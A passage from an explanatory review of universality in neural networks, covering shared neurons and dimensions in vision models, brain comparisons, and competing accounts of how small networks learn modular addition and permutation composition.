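where c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a network with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. Larger networks therefore share more neurons in total, but a smaller fraction of the neurons they have.

Two neurons can be each other's closest match without being very similar, so some pairs could arise by chance. To check this, Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks. They found few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with size, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the trend.

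They propose that networks have more features than neurons. The most useful features each have a neuron mostly to themselves, and these neurons are easy to match. The rest share neurons in combinations that differ from network to network. This would explain why so many neurons have no counterpart even if the networks represent many of the same features. The theory also predicts that Rosetta neurons should become more selective as networks grow, and Dravid and colleagues found that they do.

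### Shared dimensions

If features are spread across neurons, it makes sense to compare directions in the activations instead of individual neurons. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compares these directions in three sets of trained networks. The first set had 20 networks that differed only in their seeds, the second had 19 networks with different architectures, and the third had nine networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks, including recognising objects and solving jigsaw puzzles.

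They divided each layer's activations into principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each component d, they measured how well a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict it. They repeated this for every other network in the set and took the median correlation:

universality of d = median(r₁, r₂, …, rₘ),

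where r₁ to rₘ are the correlations for the m other networks. A score near 1 means that most of the other networks contain the same information.

Most of the roughly 229,000 dimensions in the trained networks scored close to 0, and a small minority scored close to 1. This pattern held in all three sets and at every depth. In the layer just before the output, the most widely shared dimensions grouped images by content, such as people, animals, food and sports. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but in that layer these reflected simple properties like broad changes in brightness.

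In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks using over 22,000 photographs of objects. They recorded which images each network treated as similar and summarised these similarities in 50 dimensions per network, each corresponding to a group of related images. For every pair of networks, they matched the dimensions one to one. They then scored each dimension by its average agreement with its matches, corrected for chance.

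The highest score was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the shortfall comes from the method, because repeating the analysis on the same network gave a median agreement of 0.84. A considerable gap remains, and Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete". Dimensions that few networks shared also contributed as much to each network's own pattern of similarities as widely shared ones did.

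The shared dimensions were easier to understand, however. Human raters could find no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions they saw, compared with 4% of the most shared. Most of the highly shared ones grouped images by the kind of object in them.

Architecture, size and accuracy did not explain which networks had more universal dimensions. In one group of networks with the same design and data, those trained to recognise objects and scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on tasks based on simpler image properties. Training data may also matter, because a network trained only on faces had the lowest score in a separate comparison of four networks. Some of the groups were small, so the comparisons that showed no significant difference could have missed a moderate effect.

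These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that networks agree least in deeper layers. That study matched individual neurons, and two networks can represent the same categories without having individual neurons that match. Neither study of shared dimensions examined weights, so both are evidence for shared features but not for shared circuits.

### Do animal brains have them too?

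Chen and Bonner also compared their networks with brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs. The more universal a dimension was among the trained networks, the better brain activity predicted it, with rank correlations from 0.61 to 0.68. Much of this correlation came from the components with the most variation, and controlling for the components' order reduced it to between 0.29 and 0.40. In untrained networks the correlation was even higher, at 0.84, although their shared dimensions matched the brain much less well overall. The correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that learning produced the resemblance.

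In the study by Mahner and colleagues, networks with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. They also better predicted which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out.

Olah and colleagues had proposed a more specific test. If researchers found a feature in artificial networks that biologists did not know about, and then found it in animals, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors did not qualify because neuroscientists already believed that brains had them, but some neuroscientists suggested that high-low frequency detectors might qualify.

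Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something similar in mice. They recorded neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while the mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. They used this network to design varied images that should strongly activate a given neuron, then tested them on the same mice.

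Many neurons had a field of view with two parts, one that responded to almost any piece of a preferred texture and one that required a particular fixed pattern. In about 77% of neurons, the texture part preferred higher spatial frequencies than the fixed part. Images built to this two-part description activated the neurons in live mice 86% as strongly as the original designed images. Ding and colleagues write that the arrangement "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that it helps mice find the boundaries of objects.

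This partly confirms the prediction. The live recordings support the two-part structure, but the main test of whether the neurons prefer boundaries between different frequencies used the artificial model. Of the model neurons, 39% preferred a boundary where only the frequency changed, and 22% preferred one where only the orientation changed. The mouse neurons therefore seem to respond to a wider range of boundaries than the name "high-low frequency detector" implies. They also need a specific pattern on the low-frequency side, whereas the low-frequency inputs in InceptionV1 respond to smooth patterns at almost any angle.

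Even an exact match would be evidence mainly about features. Mice and image classifiers differ greatly in their materials and how they learn, so a feature that appears in both is probably useful for seeing the natural world rather than a quirk of one training method. How much this supports universality in general depends on how many other features researchers could have looked for in animals without finding them, and nobody has counted those.

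A shared circuit would require similar connections too. Ding and colleagues used a detailed wiring map of one mouse's visual cortex and found that neurons tend to respond to a wider variety of images than the neurons that send them input. They did not show that the two-part neurons combine separate high-frequency and low-frequency inputs, as InceptionV1's detectors do. They also note that the visual cortex of primates is organised differently in important ways, so the result may not extend to monkeys or humans.

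## Do networks trained on modular addition learn one algorithm or two?

Studies of image networks have found many shared features but few shared circuits, partly because nobody can trace everything that even a small image classifier computes. Researchers have therefore trained tiny networks on arithmetic. For these networks, they know every possible input and its correct answer, and they can sometimes recover the whole algorithm from the weights. The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

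Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether networks trained on modular addition learn one algorithm or two. Yet this should be an easy case for universality, since the task is simple and the networks have similar designs.

### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorised those sums and got the others wrong. Much later in training it began to get nearly all of the others right too, which suggests that it had found a general method. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights, and it later became known as the Clock. For numbers a and b and modulus p, it has three steps:

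1. Place each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. If k is 5, each number is five places further round than the one before.
2. Add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
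3. Give each possible answer c a score, or logit, of cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer gets the highest score, and the network chooses it.

With modulus 12 and frequency 1, each number is 30 degrees further round the circle than the last. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The answer 1 therefore gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

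With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the correct answer score 0.998, only slightly less than the correct answer's 1. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from several circles. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so the correct answer has a clearly higher total.

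Step 2 requires the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b. An attention head can do this because its attention weights and the information it moves can both depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the network's four heads computed approximate products of this kind.

They also tested the account by removing parts of the logits. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, and slightly better than the original network when they kept only those frequencies. The sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

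Networks trained from four more seeds learned the same algorithm but used different frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. When the modulus is prime, a single frequency is about as arbitrary as the number of an attention head, since a circle with frequency k becomes a circle with frequency 1 if each number n is relabelled as kn. This relabelling preserves addition because a + b = c implies ka + kb = kc.

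*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the seed determines the frequencies. In the networks it studies, which are simpler and have no attention, each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned with the neuron's output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until it is the only one left in that neuron.

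### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. They gave Model B ordinary attention and fixed Model A's so that every head always weighted both numbers equally. Fixed heads like these can add the two embeddings (the points that represent the numbers) and cannot multiply them, so Model A should not have been able to use the Clock, but it still learned to add.

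Zhong and colleagues called its method the Pizza, because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge:

1. Place both numbers on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. Find the midpoint between the two points.
3. Double the midpoint's angle.
4. Score each answer c by how well its own angle matches the doubled one.

The doubling works because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, either at half the angle of the answer or directly opposite. Doubling turns both into the angle of the answer. Neurons can double the angle without multiplying because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons together can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

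The resulting logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre of the circle, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The second factor is the Clock's logit. The table gives examples for modulus 12 and frequency 1.

| Sum | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre | Clock's score for the correct answer | Pizza's score for the correct answer |
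|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 15° | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 + 9 = 1 | 195° | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the Pizza's weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9, although the three pairs have different sums. For each of these pairs, the Pizza gives every possible answer a score of zero, so the scores don't identify the correct one.

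The network therefore needs other frequencies. With modulus 12, other frequencies help only partly, because every odd frequency also puts 1 and 7 on opposite sides, while every even frequency gives the answers 8 and 2 the same score. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, and numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. Model A's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the Pizza factor is only 0.03 on the first circle but 0.53 and 0.34 on the others. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts.

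Model A had also formed three extra circles that fill the gap more directly. Each has twice the frequency of a main circle, so numbers that are opposite on the main circle coincide on the extra one. The point where they coincide is opposite the correct answer's position on the main circle. In the example with modulus 12, doubling the frequency moves both 1 and 7 to 60 degrees, which is opposite the correct answer, 8, at 240 degrees on the main circle. The extra circles had little effect on the finished network's answers, and Zhong and colleagues suspect they were left over from an earlier stage of training.

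### How to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures that can classify a network automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit changes when the embedding of a moves slightly with how it changes when the embedding of b does. The measure is the average similarity of these two effects. In the Pizza, the effects are the same because only the midpoint of the two embeddings matters. In the Clock, the effect of moving one embedding depends on the position of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Part of this difference comes directly from the design, since heads with constant attention always pass on the same mixture of the two numbers.

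The second measure, distance irrelevance, looks only at the logits of correct answers. It is

q = (average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b) / (spread among all pairs),

where spread means standard deviation. If the logits depend mainly on the difference, as in the Pizza, pairs with the same difference have similar logits and q is low. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat this as the more decisive sign of a Pizza, and use gradient symmetricity mainly to rule out the Clock.

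They also compared the two formulas with Model A's logits directly, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The second figure does not mean that Model A is partly a Clock, because the formulas share a factor and any Pizza would fit the Clock formula fairly well. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels of the two models, but the results consistently identify Model A as the Pizza and Model B as the Clock.)

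To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks that mixed the two designs, with an attention rate α ranging from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). Networks with low rates mostly scored as Pizzas and those with high rates as Clocks, with a fairly clear boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the ordinary layers more than attention, because an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is. Some networks near the boundary may use a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

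This map covers only a minority of the networks, because Zhong and colleagues left out those whose embeddings did not form clean circles. About a third (34%) of the one-layer networks met this standard, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the rest, the embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. So the original evidence suggested at least two algorithms and possibly several more.

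### Is there one strategy behind both?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy. Their argument starts from individual neurons. In the first layer after attention, they found that most neurons compute approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

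before applying their nonlinear function. The phases φ and ψ shift the two waves, so they determine which values of a and b activate the neuron most. McCracken and colleagues call this a simple neuron. Because they can relabel the numbers so that any neuron has frequency 1, they could compare neurons from different networks directly, and the ones they plotted from a Clock, a Pizza and a network without attention looked alike.

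They compare the overall strategy to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so a network can only do something similar. At frequency 17, the number 7 is one place round the circle from 0, because 17 × 7 = 119 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 59. This makes 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 neighbours. A neuron with this frequency is active for a run of neighbours, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Numbers have different neighbours at other frequencies, and when the network adds up all the scores, only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency.

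McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies this strategy needs. If a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies with modulus n, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough when n = 59, and nine are enough when the modulus is a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

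This strategy is so broad that it includes both algorithms almost automatically. An approximate coset can be a run of any length, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron following a wave fits their theorem. They also write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry out the same strategy, so their account does not contradict the findings of Zhong and colleagues at the level of strategy.

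It does exclude some possibilities, such as a network that had memorised a table of sums or one whose neurons did not follow waves. Some evidence also supports the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that divide it. But they often learned only one such frequency and several others that do not divide 66, so they were not following the theorem itself.

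The number of frequencies a network learns also depends on its design. A network with one hidden layer that receives each number as a separate input, with no learned embedding, learns every available frequency. For example, networks of this kind trained by He and colleagues on modulus 23 learned all 11 frequencies. Adding a learned embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

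McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, report a multidimensional version of the strategy for a related task, but it is harder to say whether the strategy extends to tasks such as combining permutations.

### A disc in both networks

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, published in December 2025 by some of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that the networks labelled Clock and Pizza work the same way internally, and that the Clock does not arise naturally in training.

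The group downloaded the original Model A and Model B and examined the first-layer neurons of one frequency in each. They looked at the shape formed by the neurons' values just before the nonlinear function, across all 3,481 pairs of inputs. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. The Pizza's midpoints would fill a disc. Both models produced a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each.

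The paper includes a theorem that explains the disc. Take a set of simple neurons with the same frequency, and suppose that each neuron has equal phases, so φ = ψ. The sum of its two waves is then

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The inputs a and b appear only in the two brackets, so all the neurons, however many there are, depend on the same two numbers. These numbers are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and the result is a disc.

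If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately, rather than only on the two brackets. That gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, where a point's two angles represent a and b. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc.

The theorem assumes that the neurons are simple, that φ and ψ have the same distribution, and that the phases vary over a continuous range. The first assumption rules out the Clock, because simple neurons add a function of a to a function of b, while the Clock's circle requires products of the two. So the theorem can't show that the Clock never occurs, and the argument depends on how well real neurons fit the first assumption.

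The neurons fit the simple-neuron formula well but not perfectly. McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves across a wide range of training settings, and accuracy stayed mostly intact. In the deeper layers of transformers, however, they also needed terms in cos(w(a + b)), as the Clock would predict. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports a few neurons with such terms even in the first layer of networks with ordinary attention, and concludes that attention there acts as a weak nonlinearity. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that in networks without attention, the input weights were closer to square waves than to smooth ones. The main frequency accounts for only about 81% of the power in a square wave, so the formula would leave out a noticeable part of what those neurons compute.

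To check that the two original models were not unusual, the group trained hundreds of networks of four designs. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention, and received either the sum of the two embeddings or the two embeddings concatenated.

For each neuron, the group recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. After relabelling, a neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b, so its distance from the line a = b indicates how different its phases are. Most neurons in both kinds of transformer were close to the line. The group compared the designs using a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is near 0 when they match. The difference was about 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the concatenating networks. Even the smaller difference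 was statistically significant, so the transformers were similar but not identical.

A second test checked for holes in the shapes that the neurons' values formed. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops around a hollow interior. In 100 networks of each design and depth, the first layer usually formed a disc in both kinds of transformer and a torus in the concatenating networks. Later layers in every design tended towards a circle, which represents the answer. The test ignores size and distance, so it could miss quantitative differences between networks whose values form the same shape.

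The two kinds of transformer still differed on the measures of Zhong and colleagues. *On the geometry and topology of representations* recalculated gradient symmetricity using all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, where Zhong and colleagues had used 100. On the scale used above, the difference was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, classed as very strong in the paper's table, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Some individual networks of different kinds had overlapping values on both measures, so neither measure can reliably identify a network's design. But the paper's statement that the two kinds of transformer are very close "under all metrics" is hard to reconcile with its own results.

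### Are they disagreeing about facts?

The phases explain how networks with similar neurons can have different outputs. The calculation is exact if the neurons square their inputs, a simplification that He and colleagues also use in their theory. Squaring the sum of the two waves gives

cos²(wa + φ) + cos²(wb + ψ) + 2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + ψ).

The last term multiplies a function of a by a function of b, so ordinary neurons can do the multiplication that seemed to require attention. Now suppose that each neuron contributes to the logit for c in proportion to cos(wc + φ + ψ). He and colleagues and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* both found this relation between the input and output phases in trained networks. If the phases are evenly distributed around the circle, averaging over many neurons gives

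½ cos(w(a + b − c)) when φ and ψ are independent, and

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)) when φ = ψ.

The first is the Clock's logit, apart from the factor of one half, and the second is the Pizza's logit with its distance factor squared. So the same kind of neuron can produce either output, depending on how closely its two phases match, and a network whose phases partly match would fall between the two.

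This fits the results for concatenating networks, which have no attention but score low on gradient symmetricity and high on distance irrelevance, just as a Clock would. The two measures therefore do not show that a network uses attention to add angles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* also concludes that the measures mainly detect whether the phases differ. The transformers with ordinary attention varied widely on these measures, as we would expect if their phases matched to different degrees.

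The two sides disagree about one fact, whether attention in Model B adds the angles before the neurons act. The later group has better evidence because it looked directly at what attention passes to the neurons and found a disc, whereas Zhong and colleagues inferred the Clock mainly from Model B's outputs and gradients.

This is less clearly true of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which the later group did not re-examine. The Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in that network's logits. If the logits had followed the Pizza formula exactly, the same fit would have explained only about 81%. The network's outputs were therefore closer to the Clock's, whatever happened in the first layer. The finding that its neurons compute products is compatible with simple neurons, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' values after the nonlinear function, which can itself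 create products.

The rest of the dispute is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. As with the sorting programs of Sun and Toneva, two networks can share a general strategy and differ in how they carry it out. McCracken and colleagues relate this to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts implement the solution. They think earlier researchers disagreed partly because they compared networks at different levels. If an algorithm is defined by its frequencies, even two networks that differ only in their random seed have different algorithms. If it is defined by the shape in the first layer, both kinds of transformer have the same algorithm, but the concatenating networks have another. If it is defined only as combining scores from several circles, all of these networks have the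 same algorithm.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that even the disc and the torus belong together, because the disc is a flattened torus. This standard still excludes the Clock's circle, which flattening a torus in this way could never produce. But flattening loses information, because all exactly opposite pairs land on the centre of a disc, while every pair keeps its own point on a torus. Predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong would therefore require knowing which shape it had. To find the relevant neurons in a new network, it might be enough to know that they follow waves with a few shared frequencies.

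*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, an abstract on the same work, describes the case as fully resolved and says the networks converge to the same "algorithmic and geometric solution" across architectures. That is true of the concatenating networks only if a disc and a torus count as the same geometry. The results support the more limited conclusion that waves and circles recur across seeds and designs, while the frequencies, and how closely the phases match, vary. This is weak universality, with a family of solutions narrow enough for researchers to make predictions. The pattern may also extend beyond these designs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

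A poor choice of description can also hide a similarity. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network trained on modular multiplication multiplies by adding exponents, much as the other networks add numbers. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Networks trained on multiplication had seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a quite different and less interpretable algorithm, but that analysis had used the waves that suit addition. When the researchers arranged the numbers by their exponents, the network's embedding had only a few frequencies, and its neurons fell into clear groups.

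## What recurs and what varies when networks learn to combine permutations?

Modular addition is an unusually easy test of universality because, with a prime modulus, whichever frequencies a network learns work as well as any others. Combining permutations is a harder test because the building blocks of the task differ in size and in how far they narrow down the answer. Chughtai and colleagues based their distinction between strong and weak universality on this task. Two later teams studied the same kind of network and disagreed with their account of how it works.

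### Permutations as matrices

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, or ways to rearrange five objects in a row, counting the one that leaves everything in place. Doing one permutation after another always gives a permutation, and each permutation has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group. The numbers 0 to 112, with addition modulo 113, are also a group.

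Unlike in addition, the order in which permutations are combined matters. Starting from the row 1 2 3, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives 2 3 1, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives 3 1 2. Here, ab means the result of applying b and then a. The network receives a and b and has to pick ab from the 120 possible permutations.

A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a square matrix ρ(a) to each element a of the group, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

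ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

In the simplest useful case, the matrices are single numbers. Any permutation can be built from swaps of two objects. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Combining two odd permutations gives an even one, just as −1 times −1 is 1. But half of the 120 permutations are even and half are odd, so a network that computes only the sign of the answer still has 60 candidates.

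Each permutation of five objects corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles a list of five numbers. Shuffling never changes the total of the list, and setting the total aside leaves 4 × 4 matrices, which form the standard representation. This representation is irreducible, meaning it does not split into smaller ones. Every representation is a combination of irreducible ones, and the permutations of five objects have seven of these. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation. The other six are the sign, the standard representation, the standard representation multiplied by the sign, two with 5 × 5 matrices and one with 6 × 6 matrices.

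### Multiplying the matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine group elements in three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹).

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the correct answer, abc⁻¹ leaves everything in place, and the trace is as large as possible. In the sign representation, the score is 1 if c has the right sign and −1 if not. In the standard representation, the score is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, one that is wrong by one swap scores 2, and one that puts every object in the wrong place scores −1.

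For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case. Each frequency w corresponds to a different irreducible representation. A network can use several representations at once by adding their scores.

The team first examined in detail one network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, which had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Its scores followed the trace formula for the sign and standard representations, which together explained 84.8% of the variance. Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation, and two were never active.

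Ablations supported this account. The network's loss, a measure of error, was close to zero, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that represented ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55. Removing the same part for the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009, which makes sense because the standard representation alone is enough to identify the answer. Removing the parts that represented ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately had no effect.

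The second step was the least well explained. In the neurons for the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the product was present in the neurons and that the network relied on it, but they did not show exactly how the neurons multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices.

### Which representations did the networks learn?

To test universality, the team trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. For each group, they trained a one-hidden-layer network and a transformer from four seeds each. They also trained the one-hidden-layer network on all permutations of five objects from 50 seeds.

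The general method recurred for every group and both architectures. In each case, a few representations explained between 93% and 100% of the variance in the input and output weights. Removing the terms the algorithm uses made the networks perform worse than random guessing.

The representations themselves varied in three ways across the 50 seeds:

- **Which ones:** The sign and standard representations were the most common. The standard representation multiplied by the sign and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never did.
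- **How many:** Most networks learned two, but some learned more. Across the seven groups, transformers learned fewer than the simpler networks, even though they had more parameters.
- **In what order:** The sign usually came first. The rest did not follow a strict order of size.

Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn simpler representations more often, and they counted representations with smaller matrices as simpler. The results only loosely fitted this expectation. The biggest puzzle was that networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, although both use 4 × 4 matrices and the product performs better for weights of a given size.

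This variation is why they favoured weak universality over strong. Any one or more of the five larger representations is enough to identify the answer, with or without the sign representation, so there are only 62 workable combinations. Someone examining a new network would know which representations to look for but could not predict which combination they would find.

### Counting cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets. They found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except those of the sign representation, which are single numbers.

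Permutations of four objects give a small example. Six of the 24 leave object 4 in the last place:

1234, 1324, 2134, 2314, 3124, 3214.

Combining any two of these six permutations gives one of the six, so they form a subgroup, a group within the larger group. Following each of them with a swap of the first and last places gives the six permutations that put object 4 first, which form a coset of the subgroup. The permutations that put object 4 second form another coset, and those that put it third form one more. Doing the swap before the six permutations instead of after gives a different kind of coset, the six permutations that put object 1 last.

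A neuron can use cosets to check where an object ends up. Suppose it checks whether ab, for five objects, sends object 5 to place 1. It needs to know where b sends object 5, and from which place a fills place 1. Stander and colleagues give an example of a neuron that adds one number for each:

| Place | Added if b sends object 5 here | Added if a fills place 1 from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
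| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If b sends object 5 to the same place that a fills place 1 from, the numbers cancel and object 5 ends up in place 1. If b sends object 5 to place 2 but a fills place 1 from place 1, the sum is 2, so the neuron is active and rules out every answer with object 5 in place 1. A negative sum also rules these answers out, but the neuron outputs zero in that case, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Checking all 25 pairs of an object and a place identifies the permutation. The networks also used other subgroups in the same way, including one with 20 elements.

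The evidence came from 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six. For each neuron, the researchers searched all subgroups (156 for five objects and 1,455 for six) for the one whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's values. Most neurons had a nearly constant value within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%.

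They also changed the networks to test whether the neurons work by cancellation. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. Replacing each neuron's max(0, x) with the absolute value of x reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as expected if the networks lose useful information when the sum x is negative.

The trace formula still fitted the networks' scores, but Stander and colleagues argued that this was a by-product of the networks counting how many cosets contain both ab and c. For the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1, so the two accounts give the same scores apart from a constant and can't be distinguished by testing the outputs alone.

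The choice of account affects how much two networks seem to differ. Neurons that use the cosets of one ten-element subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, matched one of the two five-dimensional representations in some runs and the second in others. Chughtai and colleagues would count these as different circuits, while Stander and colleagues regard the neurons' behaviour as identical.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

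Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. Each neuron belongs to a single representation, and its input values are constant on cosets. But neither team had worked out how the neurons fit together.

The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For permutations of four objects, one such set is the four corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. For the standard representation of permutations of five objects, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found these vectors in the weights of trained networks.

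In the circuit they describe, there is a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors u and v from the set, and all the neurons share one fixed direction d. Adding up their contributions gives each answer c the score

− Σ [u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v] × max(0, d · (u − v)),

where the sum runs over all the pairs and the dot multiplies two vectors to give a number that is largest when they point the same way.

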